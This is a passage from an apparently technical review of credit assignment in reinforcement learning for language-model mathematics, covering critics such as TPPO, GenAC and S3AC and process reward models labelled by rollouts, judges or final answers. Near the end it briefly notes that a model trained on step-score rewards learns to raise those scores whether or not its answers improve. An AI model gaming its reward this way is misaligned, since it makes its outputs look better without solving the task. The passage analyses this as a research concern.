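| Value afterwards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Change in log-odds | | 0 | +0.41 | −2.60 | 0 |

Step 3 lowers the odds of success from 3 to 2 to 1 to 9, so it is 13.5 times as likely to occur in a continuation that fails as in one that succeeds.

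An ordinary critic makes a fresh prediction at each token. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds it to a running total, and converts the total into a probability. To represent a lasting drop, it needs one strongly negative output followed by zeros, whereas an ordinary critic has to produce the lower value again at every later token. The target is still the final reward, but the loss is cross-entropy, a standard loss for probabilities, instead of squared error. Each output affects all later predictions, so its gradient is the sum of their errors:

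$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\ge i}(v_t-R)$$

Outputs at different positions therefore get different training signals, even though the target is the same everywhere.

Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that this critic is accurate. A running total of log-odds changes can represent any sequence of probabilities, including a wrong one, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned outputs need not match the true ratios. They report an average output of about −0.0005 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0021. Step 3 requires a single output of −2.60, which would be more than a thousand standard deviations from the average. Even if every output were two standard deviations below average, the critic would need about 550 tokens to register that drop. If these figures are typical of the trained critic, its predictions fall gradually over a long stretch of a failing response and don't mark the token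 where it failed.

### A small gain in tracking and a large gain in scores

To isolate the effect of the new design, Wang and colleagues trained several critics on the same frozen actor. The ordinary critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.51% of the time with a squared-error loss and 50.70% with cross-entropy. The cumulative critic reached 52.71%, with a 95% interval of 51.67% to 53.77%.

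This test probably understates how well the critics detect changes in value, because it includes stretches where the value hardly changes and the direction of the Monte Carlo difference is mostly due to chance. On a stricter version that keeps only changes larger than one standard error, the cumulative critic scores 53.94% and the ordinary critic with cross-entropy scores 51.14%. About a third of the stretches with no real change would still pass that filter. Accuracy on large drops alone would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

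When each critic trained alongside its own actor, TPPO averaged 7.0 points higher than PPO on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points higher for Qwen3-8B-Base. With only one response per problem, the gain for the 8B model was 7.5 points.

From the second checkpoint on, the paper also found that TPPO's advantages agreed in sign with rollout-based advantages 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's did, which seems to explain these gains. However, at λ = 1 the advantage is the reward minus the prediction, so its sign follows the reward whenever the prediction is between 0 and 1. The rollout-based advantage has the same sign unless all the rollouts end the same way as the response, in which case it is zero and almost any critic is counted as disagreeing.

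Such settled prefixes were more common with the PPO-trained actor. At the last checkpoint, the Monte Carlo value changed at all in 48.6% of the PPO-trained actor's stretches, compared with 67.6% of the TPPO-trained actor's. This 19.0-point difference is close to the 19.4-point gain in agreement on signs, and the two figures are within two points of each other at all five checkpoints. The gain therefore seems to reflect that the TPPO-trained actor's outcomes stayed undecided for longer, and it is not good evidence of more accurate credit.

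Part of TPPO's improvement in benchmark scores comes from the loss. PPO with cross-entropy alone scored higher than ordinary PPO but lower than TPPO. The cumulative critic with squared error deteriorated early in training. TPPO's predictions also had a smaller absolute error at every position tested, which reduces noise in the actor's updates.

Some of TPPO's gain probably comes from predictions that change within a response, because a better estimate of each problem's difficulty can't explain all of it. SPPO, which was in the same comparison, predicts one success rate per problem and uses it as the baseline for every token. It scored 35.6% and 38.0% on the two models, about the same as PPO and GRPO, whereas TPPO scored 41.6% and 45.9%.

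Those predictions needn't locate the error, though. At λ = 1, even a perfect critic improves on a group baseline mainly by not penalizing the steps after the error, and to do that a critic only has to detect the failure at some point. If the response continues for 3,000 tokens after the error and the critic detects the failure 300 tokens late, it still avoids penalizing most of the later text.

Wang and colleagues also trained with λ = 0, where the actor's credit for each segment is the critic's predicted change in value. TPPO still outperformed PPO with this setting, which suggests that its critic's predicted changes contain some useful information. But PPO's critic predicted the direction of changes no better than chance, so TPPO's critic needed to be only slightly informative to do better.

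### A critic that reasons before it scores

*Bringing Value Models Back* attributes the problem to ordinary critics estimating a prefix's value in a single pass. A network of fixed depth can perform only a limited number of computations in sequence. Results in complexity theory show that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, such a network can't compute the values of some decision problems. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit. The results concern specially constructed problems, so they don't show whether the limit matters for school or competition mathematics.

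The paper therefore also includes an experiment in which the researchers trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one frozen model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with ten runs for each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between runs. Critics that reasoned before predicting a value had lower errors at every size, and the larger ones did better.

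The method, GenAC, divides a response into segments of about 120 tokens and asks the critic for a score at each boundary. The prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the size of the actor and its recent average success rate. The critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then an integer from 0 to 10, which a program divides by 10. Training has three stages:

1. The critic learns to imitate reasoning that GPT-5 wrote about partial solutions.
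2. The actor stays frozen while the critic learns by reinforcement learning. It earns $1-(R-\hat v)^2$ for a score $\hat v$ when the response's reward is $R$, and 0 if the program can't read the score.
3. The actor and critic train together.

The critic's mean squared error against Monte Carlo values fell from 0.137 after the first stage to 0.051 after the second. GPT-5's error was 0.129, which the paper attributes to it lacking information about how often this particular actor fails. Skipping the first stage raised the final error only slightly, to 0.056, so the imitation mainly stabilises the length of the critic's reasoning.

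An error of 0.051 means that a typical prediction misses by about 0.23, although noise in the reference values, which use 16 rollouts each, accounts for some of this. By comparison, the standard error of a nine-rollout estimate is at most 0.17. The critic also scores in tenths, so the gain from step 2 of the running example is the smallest change it can register.

In a ranking test, the critics had to pick the best of several possible next segments from the same prefix, with 32 rollouts per candidate as the reference:

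| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative critic was clearly better, but it still failed to pick the best of eight segments two times out of three. In some of those cases, the top segments were probably too close in value for 32 rollouts to separate. The ordinary critic also beat chance, whereas PPO's critic did not for most of training in a similar test by Kazemnejad and colleagues. This may be because the ordinary critic learned the values of a frozen actor, while the values PPO's critic has to learn change as its actor is trained.

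The paper estimates that each GenAC training iteration takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. VinePPO with four rollouts per boundary would take 4.3 times as much as PPO. Scoring each response at five points instead of about 33 would reduce GenAC's computation to 2.1 times that of GRPO.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps with each method and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

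| | First run | Two further runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 50.2%, 49.5% | 50.0% |
| RLOO | 49.9% | – | – |
| VC-PPO | 50.4% | 51.2%, 50.9% | 50.9% |
| GenAC | 51.9% | – | – |

A single run is too little evidence for the paper's claim that GenAC is clearly distinguished from the other methods. GenAC scored about 1 point above VC-PPO's mean and 0.7 above VC-PPO's best run, while VC-PPO's runs differed from each other by up to 0.8. A simple t-test that treats the GenAC run as a fourth draw from VC-PPO's distribution gives p ≈ 0.17. Almost all of the lead comes from two benchmarks, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, another American competition. On the other four, GenAC was within half a point of VC-PPO's mean. The methods trained for the same number of steps, so GenAC used far more computation, although its lead was still growing when training ended.

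### Starting the critic well

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary one-pass critic but changes how it starts training. In the paper's 35-billion-parameter model, the critic's untrained output layer, called the value head, has only 2,048 parameters, but it accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. Training software usually shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, so the head's large gradient also shrinks the updates to the rest of the network.

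The researchers tried to correct the imbalance by giving the head smaller starting weights and raising the limit from 1 to 10, but this made little difference to the critic's final loss. The smaller weights reduced the loss from 0.72 to 0.45 early in pretraining, but only from 0.24 to 0.21 at the end. With the higher limit, the software shrank 12.5% of updates instead of 99.7%, yet the final loss was 0.20 either way.

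Shen and colleagues also found a gap in the pretraining data. Only 5.0% of the untrained actor's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic pretrained only on the early responses may learn to predict that long reasoning fails. They therefore included responses from actors of different strengths. The resulting critic predicted outcomes better early in training, and the actor finished with an average score of 80.8%, compared with 79.9%. This critic also had nearly ten times as much pretraining text, so better coverage may not be the only reason for the improvement. The method also requires responses from existing stronger models.

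S3AC is the largest of these tests, with models of up to 397 billion parameters. It compares its method with GRPO-X, a modernised GRPO. At 35 billion parameters, the critic raised the average from 76.4% to 80.5%. Some of this gain came from also using the critic to predict how hard each problem is and favour those of medium difficulty. Choosing problems uniformly instead gave an average of 79.0%. The 397-billion-parameter run didn't use this selection, and its average still rose from 85.1% to 87.3%.

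The benefit was largest with one response per problem, where there is no group to provide a baseline. The 35-billion-parameter model reached 80.9% with the critic, while two methods that used the whole-batch average peaked at 70.4% and 67.4% and then declined. In long failed responses, the critic gave advantages near zero on hard problems and below −1 on easy ones, on a scale where failure earns −1 and success +1. This is strong evidence that a critic can learn how difficult problems are. For changes within a response, the paper gives only two examples, in which the predicted value rises as the model identifies the answer.

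The critic for the 397-billion-parameter model also had a lower loss than the critic for the smaller model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that ordinary critics don't improve with size, because the two critics predicted different actors on different data, and a stronger actor's outcomes may be easier to predict.

### Critics against group baselines

The four studies allow a direct comparison of average accuracy. The GenAC row uses VC-PPO as its version of PPO and gives the mean of three runs for both baselines. The S3AC rows use GRPO-X.

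| Repair and model | GRPO | PPO | PPO with repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O, Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.3% | 37.6% | 45.6% |
| SP3O, Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.9% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| TPPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| TPPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| GenAC, Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.0% | 50.9% | 51.9% |
| S3AC, 35 billion parameters | 76.4% | – | 80.5% |
| S3AC, 397 billion parameters | 85.1% | – | 87.3% |

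PPO without the repairs scores within two points of GRPO in every row that includes both, and methods with repaired critics score 2 to 7 points higher than GRPO.

The size of these leads depends heavily on the setup. The studies by Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues come from overlapping teams and use nearly the same mathematics benchmarks, but ordinary PPO on Qwen3-8B-Base scored 48.5% in one and 37.5% in the other. The studies used different training problems and perhaps other different settings. This 11-point gap is larger than the gain from either repair, and the repaired critic in the lower-scoring study did worse than ordinary PPO in the other. A repair may well look more effective when the PPO it starts from is weak.

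Batch size also matters. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO with GRPO at several batch sizes. On Pendulum, a simple control task, GRPO matched or beat PPO at the largest batch size in every setting. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PPO still led at the largest batch size in some settings. These results may not carry over to mathematics, but GRPO's lead at large batch sizes makes sense if a critic mainly reduces noise, because a large batch already averages out much of that noise.

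A critic also takes time to train and run. Shen and colleagues report that it adds 27–40% to the time per training step compared with GRPO-X. They didn't systematically test how much their results vary between training runs.

### Single steps

Even a perfect critic would have given the actor little step-level credit in these experiments, except in TPPO's experiment with λ = 0. The main runs for SP3O, TPPO and GenAC used λ = 1. S3AC sets λ to $1-1/(1.5\,T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, so the final reward still has about half its weight at the first token. If each step of the running example is 100 tokens long and the critic's predictions are perfect, this rule gives the last token of step 2 an advantage of −0.40 and that of step 3 −0.58. The update therefore still penalises the promising approach about 70% as much as the dropped minus sign.

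The accuracy tests are also too coarse to isolate a single line of a derivation. Wang and colleagues compared points a tenth of a response apart, which is 400 tokens in a 4,000-token response. GenAC's 120-token segments are the finest unit in the four studies. In one GenAC example, the model wrongly dismisses a valid solution. The generative critic's score falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at that step, while the ordinary critic's predictions are misleading.

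None of the studies checks systematically whether the critic's largest drop falls on the step with the largest drop in Monte Carlo value. GenAC's ranking test comes closest, but it only compares alternatives from one prefix. Finding the damaging step requires comparing changes along a whole response, and each change combines the errors of two predictions. If GenAC's errors of 0.23 were independent, the error in a change would be about 0.3, compared with a true drop of 0.50 at step 3. Errors at neighbouring prefixes probably partly cancel, but with 33 segments in a response, noise close to 0.3 would often produce a larger apparent drop at another step.

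## Labelling steps automatically to train process reward models

Process reward models (PRMs) score each step of a response, much as a critic scores each prefix, but they usually learn from a label for each step instead of from the final reward.

Human annotators supplied the first labels, judging the steps of mathematical solutions for Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). Lightman and colleagues produced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labelled steps. Both teams compared PRMs with outcome reward models, which give one score to a whole response. According to *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023), the two kinds of model did about equally well on grade-school problems, but the PRM was clearly better on the harder MATH problems. Lightman and colleagues also suggested that labels up to the first wrong step are enough to train a PRM, and much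 later work relies on this.

Because human labels are expensive, the *Math-Shepherd* team used rollouts instead.

### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a model called the completer continues the response $N$ times from the end of the step. If $m$ of these rollouts reach the correct answer, the step can get a soft label or a hard one:

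$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0\end{cases}$$

The soft label is the Monte Carlo value of the prefix. The hard label calls a step good if even one rollout succeeds.

The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions using a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts per step. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential" fit easily into ordinary language-model training. They then used the PRM to choose among 256 answers to each problem, ranking each by its lowest step score. On 500 MATH problems, this method reached 44.5% with LLaMA2-70B, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. With DeepSeek-67B, the figures were 47.0%, 45.3% and 45.4%, respectively.

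The labels therefore carry some useful information, but any single label can easily be wrong. With eight rollouts per step, the running example looks like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value afterwards (the average soft label) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chance that the hard label is "good" | 99.6% | 99.9% | 57% | 57% | 0% |

Step 3 drops the minus sign, but it is labelled good more often than bad. Each rollout from it fails with probability 0.9, and the step is labelled bad only if all eight fail, which happens 43% of the time ($0.9^8$).

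Hard problems cause the opposite error. If the completer solves a problem only 1% of the time, a sound first step that leaves this rate unchanged gets a bad label 92% of the time with eight rollouts ($0.99^8$). More rollouts reduce this error but make wrong steps more likely to get good labels. With 64 rollouts per step, the sound step gets a bad label 53% of the time, but the dropped minus sign gets a good label 99.9% of the time.

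Soft labels don't have this trade-off, since more rollouts bring them closer to the true value. But they depend on how hard the problem is. The sound step on the hard problem has an average soft label of 0.01, while the sign error in the running example averages 0.10, so a PRM that learned these labels perfectly would score the error higher than the sound step.

### Searching for the first error

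Labelling every step of a 64-step response with eight rollouts takes about 500 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to about 48 with a method called OmegaPRM. To find the first error in a response with a wrong answer, OmegaPRM runs rollouts from the middle. If any of them succeeds, the search continues in the second half, and if all fail, it continues in the first half. Each round halves the remaining text, so a response of $M$ steps needs about $\log_2 M$ rounds.

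The search assumes that at least one rollout succeeds from every sound prefix (no false negatives) and that none succeeds once the response contains an error (no false positives).

Completers can recover from a wrong step, so the result depends on which steps the search tests. If it first tests the running example after step 3, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts fail, and one more test after step 2 then almost always identifies step 3 correctly. If it instead starts after step 2, which passes, and then tests after step 4, it identifies step 3 only if the rollouts from both step 4 and step 3 all fail, which happens 19% of the time. In 57% of cases it wrongly identifies step 5, which only states the answer.

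In the earlier example about coloured tiles, the model writes 7 × 8 = 54 in step 1 and corrects it in step 2. Its chance of success after step 1 is still 0.50, so there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. The search will almost never find this error, although a human grader would mark it as the first invalid step.

OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts in a tree and searches the failed ones for further errors. It prioritises short responses and failures that began from a prefix where most rollouts succeed, because these failures contain avoidable mistakes. This method produced 1.5 million labels. Using the resulting PRM to weight votes among several answers raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Plain voting usually helps too, so the step scores probably account for only part of that gain.

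### Where wrong labels come from

The completer's strength is one source of error. A weak completer fails from sound prefixes, so the labels place the first error too early, while a strong one repairs mistakes, so the labels place it too late. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on the 3,400 human-labelled responses of *ProcessBench*, running eight rollouts from each step and comparing the first step with no successful rollout to the first error marked by people. The labels were wrong for 56.2% of responses with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Labels that came too early were concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that came too late were concentrated on problems that it usually solved, where the labels were often close to the true error but a step or more after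 it.

Using a larger completer doesn't reliably make the labels more accurate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels on part of PRM800K. The labels matched for only 61% to 67% of steps. Labels from general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters agreed with the human labels on 61%, 61% and 63% of steps, while those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model agreed on 66%.

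Self-correction can hide an error even when the completer is of suitable strength. In the running example, a tenth of the continuations after step 3 correct the missing minus sign, and with hard labels one of these is enough to label the step good. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, sampled 1,000 steps from PRM800K and found that some that people had marked wrong still led to correct answers.

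Rollouts can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, for instance if a continuation of step 3 drops a second minus sign and the two errors cancel. The original response can do the same, and Ding and colleagues say their method can't detect errors in responses that reach the right answer.

### Correcting the labels

Sun and colleagues account for problem difficulty by dividing the value after a step by the value at the start of the problem. They label a step bad if the ratio is 0.5 or less. Step 3 of the running example is bad because its ratio is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, while the sound step on the hard problem is good because its ratio is 0.01/0.01 = 1. Because this rule needs an accurate starting value, the method begins with 16 rollouts and adds more until over ten have succeeded, which takes about 1,100 rollouts on a problem with a success rate of 0.01.

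The researchers also begin their binary search earlier in the response on hard problems, where they found that errors tend to come sooner. Together with the variable number of rollouts, this reduced labelling work by 64% compared with checking steps in order. Instead of counting successes, the method weights each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity, which is higher for less likely text. This choice is questionable because it gives improbable rollouts extra weight, whereas a simple count already estimates the success rate without bias.

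A PRM trained on 50,000 of these labels did well at choosing among 128 answers from other models. When Phi-3-mini generated the answers to 500 MATH problems, choosing with this PRM gave 57.2% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 48.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

Ding and colleagues also use the completer's success rate on the problem, but partly as a filter. They run step-by-step rollouts only for wrong responses to problems that the completer usually solves. For positive examples, they take responses with correct answers to such problems and assume that every step is sound. They then soften the labels just before the apparent error. If $t^*$ is the first step from which no rollout succeeds, the two steps before it get the label

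$$\hat y_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{p},\,1\right)$$

where $c_t$ is the success rate after step $t$ and $p$ is the success rate on the whole problem. All other steps keep their hard labels.

In the running example, the rollouts place the error at step 4 or step 5 instead of step 3 in 57% of cases. Step 3 is then one or two steps before the apparent error, so it gets a softened label, which averages about 0.35 instead of 1. Sound steps also get slightly lower labels. Even when the rollouts correctly place the error at step 3, the label for step 1 averages about 0.87, because lucky results can't raise it above the limit of 1, but unlucky ones still lower it.

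The share of wrong labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with the Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with the Qwen one. Some of this improvement probably comes from leaving out hard problems rather than labelling them better, but the method needs little compute. It produced 197,000 training examples in 375 GPU-hours, partly with a completer of only 1.5 billion parameters.

To handle self-correction, Xie and colleagues use a second language model as a judge, which checks whether each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With a perfect judge, step 3 would always be labelled bad, because the continuations that restore the minus sign would count as failures. The judge doesn't help with the sound step on the hard problem, because there are usually no successful rollouts to check.

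This correction raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 71%. Xie and colleagues then train a PRM on the corrected labels and compare its scores with those labels. Where the two differ by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the PRM's score and start training again. They repeat this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

Relabelling can remove random errors, because the PRM was trained on many similar steps and a few unlucky rollouts have little influence on its score. It is less likely to remove systematic errors. If completers usually recover from a certain kind of mistake and the judge fails to detect it, the PRM will learn to score such mistakes as correct, and relabelling will keep the wrong labels.

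In one of the paper's examples, a response to a factorisation problem treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A PRM trained on the original rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. Training on the judge's corrected labels lowered the score to 42.6, and relabelling lowered it to 35.8.

### Finding the first invalid step

The responses in *ProcessBench* come from four sets of problems, ranging from grade-school mathematics to olympiads. The model has to identify the exact step that people marked in each flawed response and report no error in each sound one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on these two groups, so a model that accepts every response scores 0.

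The table gives averages over the four sets. All the trained PRMs have 7 billion parameters.

| Source of step labels | Flawed responses with the right step named | Sound responses accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 19% | 95% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts with softened labels (Ding and colleagues) | 53% | 66% | 59.1 |
| Rollouts with a judge and relabelling (Xie and colleagues) | 47% | 74% | 57.4 |
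| People (PRM800K) | 42% | 90% | 56.5 |
| Rollouts and a large judge in agreement (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 63% | 89% | 73.5 |
| No trained PRM: QwQ-32B-Preview as judge | 69% | 74% | 71.5 |

Uncorrected rollout labels do worst by far. On the hardest set, the PRM trained on them accepts 95% of the sound responses but locates the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Xie and colleagues got a similar average F1 of 30.4 from their own uncorrected labels. Adding the judge raised it to 44.3, or about 47 when recalculated from the paper's accuracies, and relabelling raised it to 57.4.

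The PRM that Ding and colleagues trained on rollouts has a higher average score than one trained on human labels, and they describe it as better. Its lead comes from the two easier sets. On the two hardest, it scores 45.9 and 44.2, compared with 50.7 and 44.3 for the PRM trained on human labels. It finds more errors on those two sets but also reports errors in about half of the error-free responses, so the PRM trained on human labels would be a better choice for avoiding false alarms.

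In a check of 60 flawed responses, the PRM also located calculation errors (15 of 20) more often than logical errors (9 of 20) or conceptual errors (10 of 20). These samples are small, but the pattern is plausible for a PRM trained on labels based on final answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, described in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* (2025), has the highest score in the table. Its training set includes only examples on which the rollouts and a large judge model agreed. The set is also larger, with 1.5 million examples compared with 264,000 for the human-labelled PRM, so the model's lead doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

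A smaller experiment by Ding and colleagues better separates the effects of softening and filtering. With about 100,000 examples, their softened labels gave an F1 of 56.8 alone and 60.8 after filtering by a judge, QwQ-32B. Ordinary rollout labels filtered by the same judge gave 52.5. At this scale, filtering the softened labels added 4 points, and softening added about 8 points when the labels were filtered. The remaining gap to 73.5 may come from more data, a better judge or both.

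Using a judge directly avoids training a PRM, but it can be slow. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long reasoning before its verdict, scored 53.4 and handled 0.5 responses per second on four processors. A PRM handled 44 per second on the same hardware.

### A value estimator marked on another question

Better label statistics can't close the whole gap, because rollouts and *ProcessBench* measure different things. A PRM with unlimited training data would learn the average label for each prefix. With soft labels, this is the completer's value $V$, so the PRM is essentially a critic for a frozen model. With hard labels from eight rollouts, it is the chance of at least one success:

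$$1-(1-V)^8$$

This is still a measure of value, but on a stretched scale. A value of 0.60 becomes 0.999, 0.10 becomes 0.57 and 0.01 becomes 0.08. If scores below 0.5 count as errors, the PRM accepts every prefix with a value above about 0.083. In the running example, it would accept the dropped minus sign in step 3 and mark step 5 as the first error. On the problem with a 1% success rate, it would reject a sound first step. These outputs are correct given its training labels, so more data of the same kind wouldn't change them.

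Dividing by the starting value, as Sun and colleagues do, fixes the second mistake and, with their threshold, the first. But a step's effect on the value still doesn't show whether the step is valid. In the tile example, the false product in step 1 lowers the value only from 0.60 to 0.50, a ratio of 0.83, so the step passes. Listing the remaining cases by hand in step 3 is valid but lowers the value to 0.25, a ratio of 0.42, so it fails. Failing step 3 could be useful for training the model, since the step did reduce its chances, but on *ProcessBench* it is a labelling error.

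Choosing the best of several complete answers is closer to what rollout labels measure. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each problem, the best PRM from Ding and colleagues and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B both selected a correct one 70.1% of the time, though their scores on *ProcessBench* differ by more than 14 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that rollouts give a good overall signal of a response's quality, while a judge gives more precise information about individual steps. However, this selection test isn't very sensitive, because majority voting already scored 68.7% and a perfect selector would have scored 75.7%.

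### Learning step scores from final answers

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses neither rollouts nor step labels. Like a critic, its PRM is trained only on whether each complete response ended correctly, but it has a different target. The method assumes that a response is correct exactly when every step is correct, so a wrong final answer means that at least one step is wrong, and the PRM has to learn which steps those are.

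The PRM gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ of containing an error. Training combines these probabilities into a single prediction for the response and compares it with the outcome. The most direct combination is the maximum, since one error is enough to make the response wrong. In practice this failed because the last prefix contains the whole response, so the PRM could predict the outcome from that prefix alone. It learned to output values near zero for all earlier steps and a high value at the end.

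The paper therefore uses a weighted average:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight. A small $\alpha$ brings the average close to the maximum, and a large $\alpha$ brings it close to the plain mean.

Suppose the PRM gives the five prefixes of the running example error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The first two each get less than 1% of the weight with $\alpha = 0.2$, and about 12% with $\alpha = 1$. The response is wrong, so training raises the error probabilities of all five prefixes in proportion to these weights, including the two sound ones. Correct responses with similar openings push those two probabilities back down. Group baselines rely on the same kind of averaging, but here the weights also shift most of the blame to steps with high error probabilities.

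The paper's main experiments use $\alpha = 1$. At this setting, no prefix can have more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another, because every $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The method is therefore closer to a plain average than its name suggests.

Training also ignores the effect of each $p_t$ on the weights. Otherwise, a failure would lower, rather than raise, the error probability of any prefix that is more than $\alpha$ below the combined prediction. That helps if the current scores are right, but it locks in early mistakes. In a test with $\alpha = 0.2$, ignoring this effect raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

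The paper proves that, for a small enough $\alpha$, the true error labels are the only minimum of the expected loss. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often sound prefixes appear in wrong responses than in correct ones. On a problem with a 1% success rate, a sound opening common to all attempts appears in 99 wrong responses for every correct one, so the limit has to be high and $\alpha$ correspondingly small. Hard problems are therefore difficult for this method too, although it uses no rollouts. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the minimum, or that $\alpha = 1$ is small enough.

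### Results without step labels

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the Math-Shepherd responses, using only the correctness of the final answers as labels. The model's average F1 on *ProcessBench* was 40.2, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's own hard labels and 38.1 for PQM, which learns to rank steps and uses rollout labels to estimate the first error. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the new method, which needs no extra sampling, scored 37.6 and the best alternative 30.9. But on the two hardest sets, the Qwen model scored 26.2 and 19.9, below PQM's 28.5 and 24.5.

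The comparison also includes a version of Ding and colleagues' method, which scored 29.1, about half of the 59.1 in their own paper. This version used Math-Shepherd's responses and an older completer, whereas the original used responses and rollouts mostly from newer Qwen models. The difference suggests that the source of the responses can matter as much as the labelling rule. The comparison therefore doesn't show that outcome labels beat softened rollout labels at their best.

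A separate experiment tests the weakest-link idea using human judgments of whether each response contains an error. The researchers took 30,000 responses from PRM800K, labelled each one by whether people had found any error in it, and discarded the error locations. Qwen3-4B, trained on these labels with $\alpha = 0.2$, reached an F1 of 64.3, close to the same model trained with every step label. This is strong evidence that a PRM can learn to locate errors without step labels, provided that the training data reliably identifies which responses contain one. Final answers don't provide that information, because a flawed response can still end correctly.

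To test how much such cases matter, the researchers replaced up to 20% of the sound responses with flawed ones that were still labelled "correct". F1 fell only to 62.0. Such noise therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the gap between 64.3 and 40.2. The different base models and training responses probably matter more.

The method also worked outside mathematics. On a dataset of reasoning in 14 subjects, including law and physics, it scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a PRM trained on every step label. The researchers again derived the response labels from step labels. The best $\alpha$ was 0.03, so a new subject may need a new setting, and choosing it requires some examples with known error locations.

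### Longer responses and self-correction

For a response of 23,000 tokens divided into 230 steps, running eight rollouts from every step would take about 1,840 rollouts, while a binary search would take about 64. But the search assumes that the model doesn't notice and repair its mistakes, and the model has more chances to do so in a long response. A wrong result in the first round sends the search to the wrong half of the response, about 11,500 tokens, and later rounds can't correct this.

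Learning from outcomes needs no rollouts, however long the solution, but the weakest-link assumption fails when a model corrects itself. In the tile example, the wrong product, 54, would make every later prefix count as erroneous, even though step 2 corrects it. If the model then solved the problem, training would treat the wrong product as sound. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes removing retracted statements so that the PRM scores only the reasoning still in use. The paper doesn't test this proposal, which would require another system to identify them.

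The number of steps is another difficulty. The responses in that paper typically have no more than a few dozen steps, and the paper describes it as uncertain whether its weighted average would work with hundreds. With $\alpha = 1$ and 230 steps, no single prefix could have more than about 1.2% of the weight. *Math-Shepherd* limited its training sequences to 512 tokens. In the *InT* study, most first errors came after the 50th step, and most of the responses used to train these PRMs were shorter than that.

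## Using step scores as rewards during training

Most of the tests described so far used process reward models (PRMs) to choose among finished answers or to find errors. Using PRM scores as training rewards is harder, because the model being trained learns to raise those scores, whether or not its answers improve. Setlur and colleagues report that in earlier training experiments, automatically labelled PRMs improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

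Reported gains are much larger for later designs. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the rewards penalized the right steps, since a model can also improve because of less noise, a better-informed scorer or more feedback on hard problems.

### Adding up the scores

The simplest design gives the model each step's score as a reward and trains it to maximise the total. Suppose the scores in the running example are the values after each step:

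| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Change in score | 0 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

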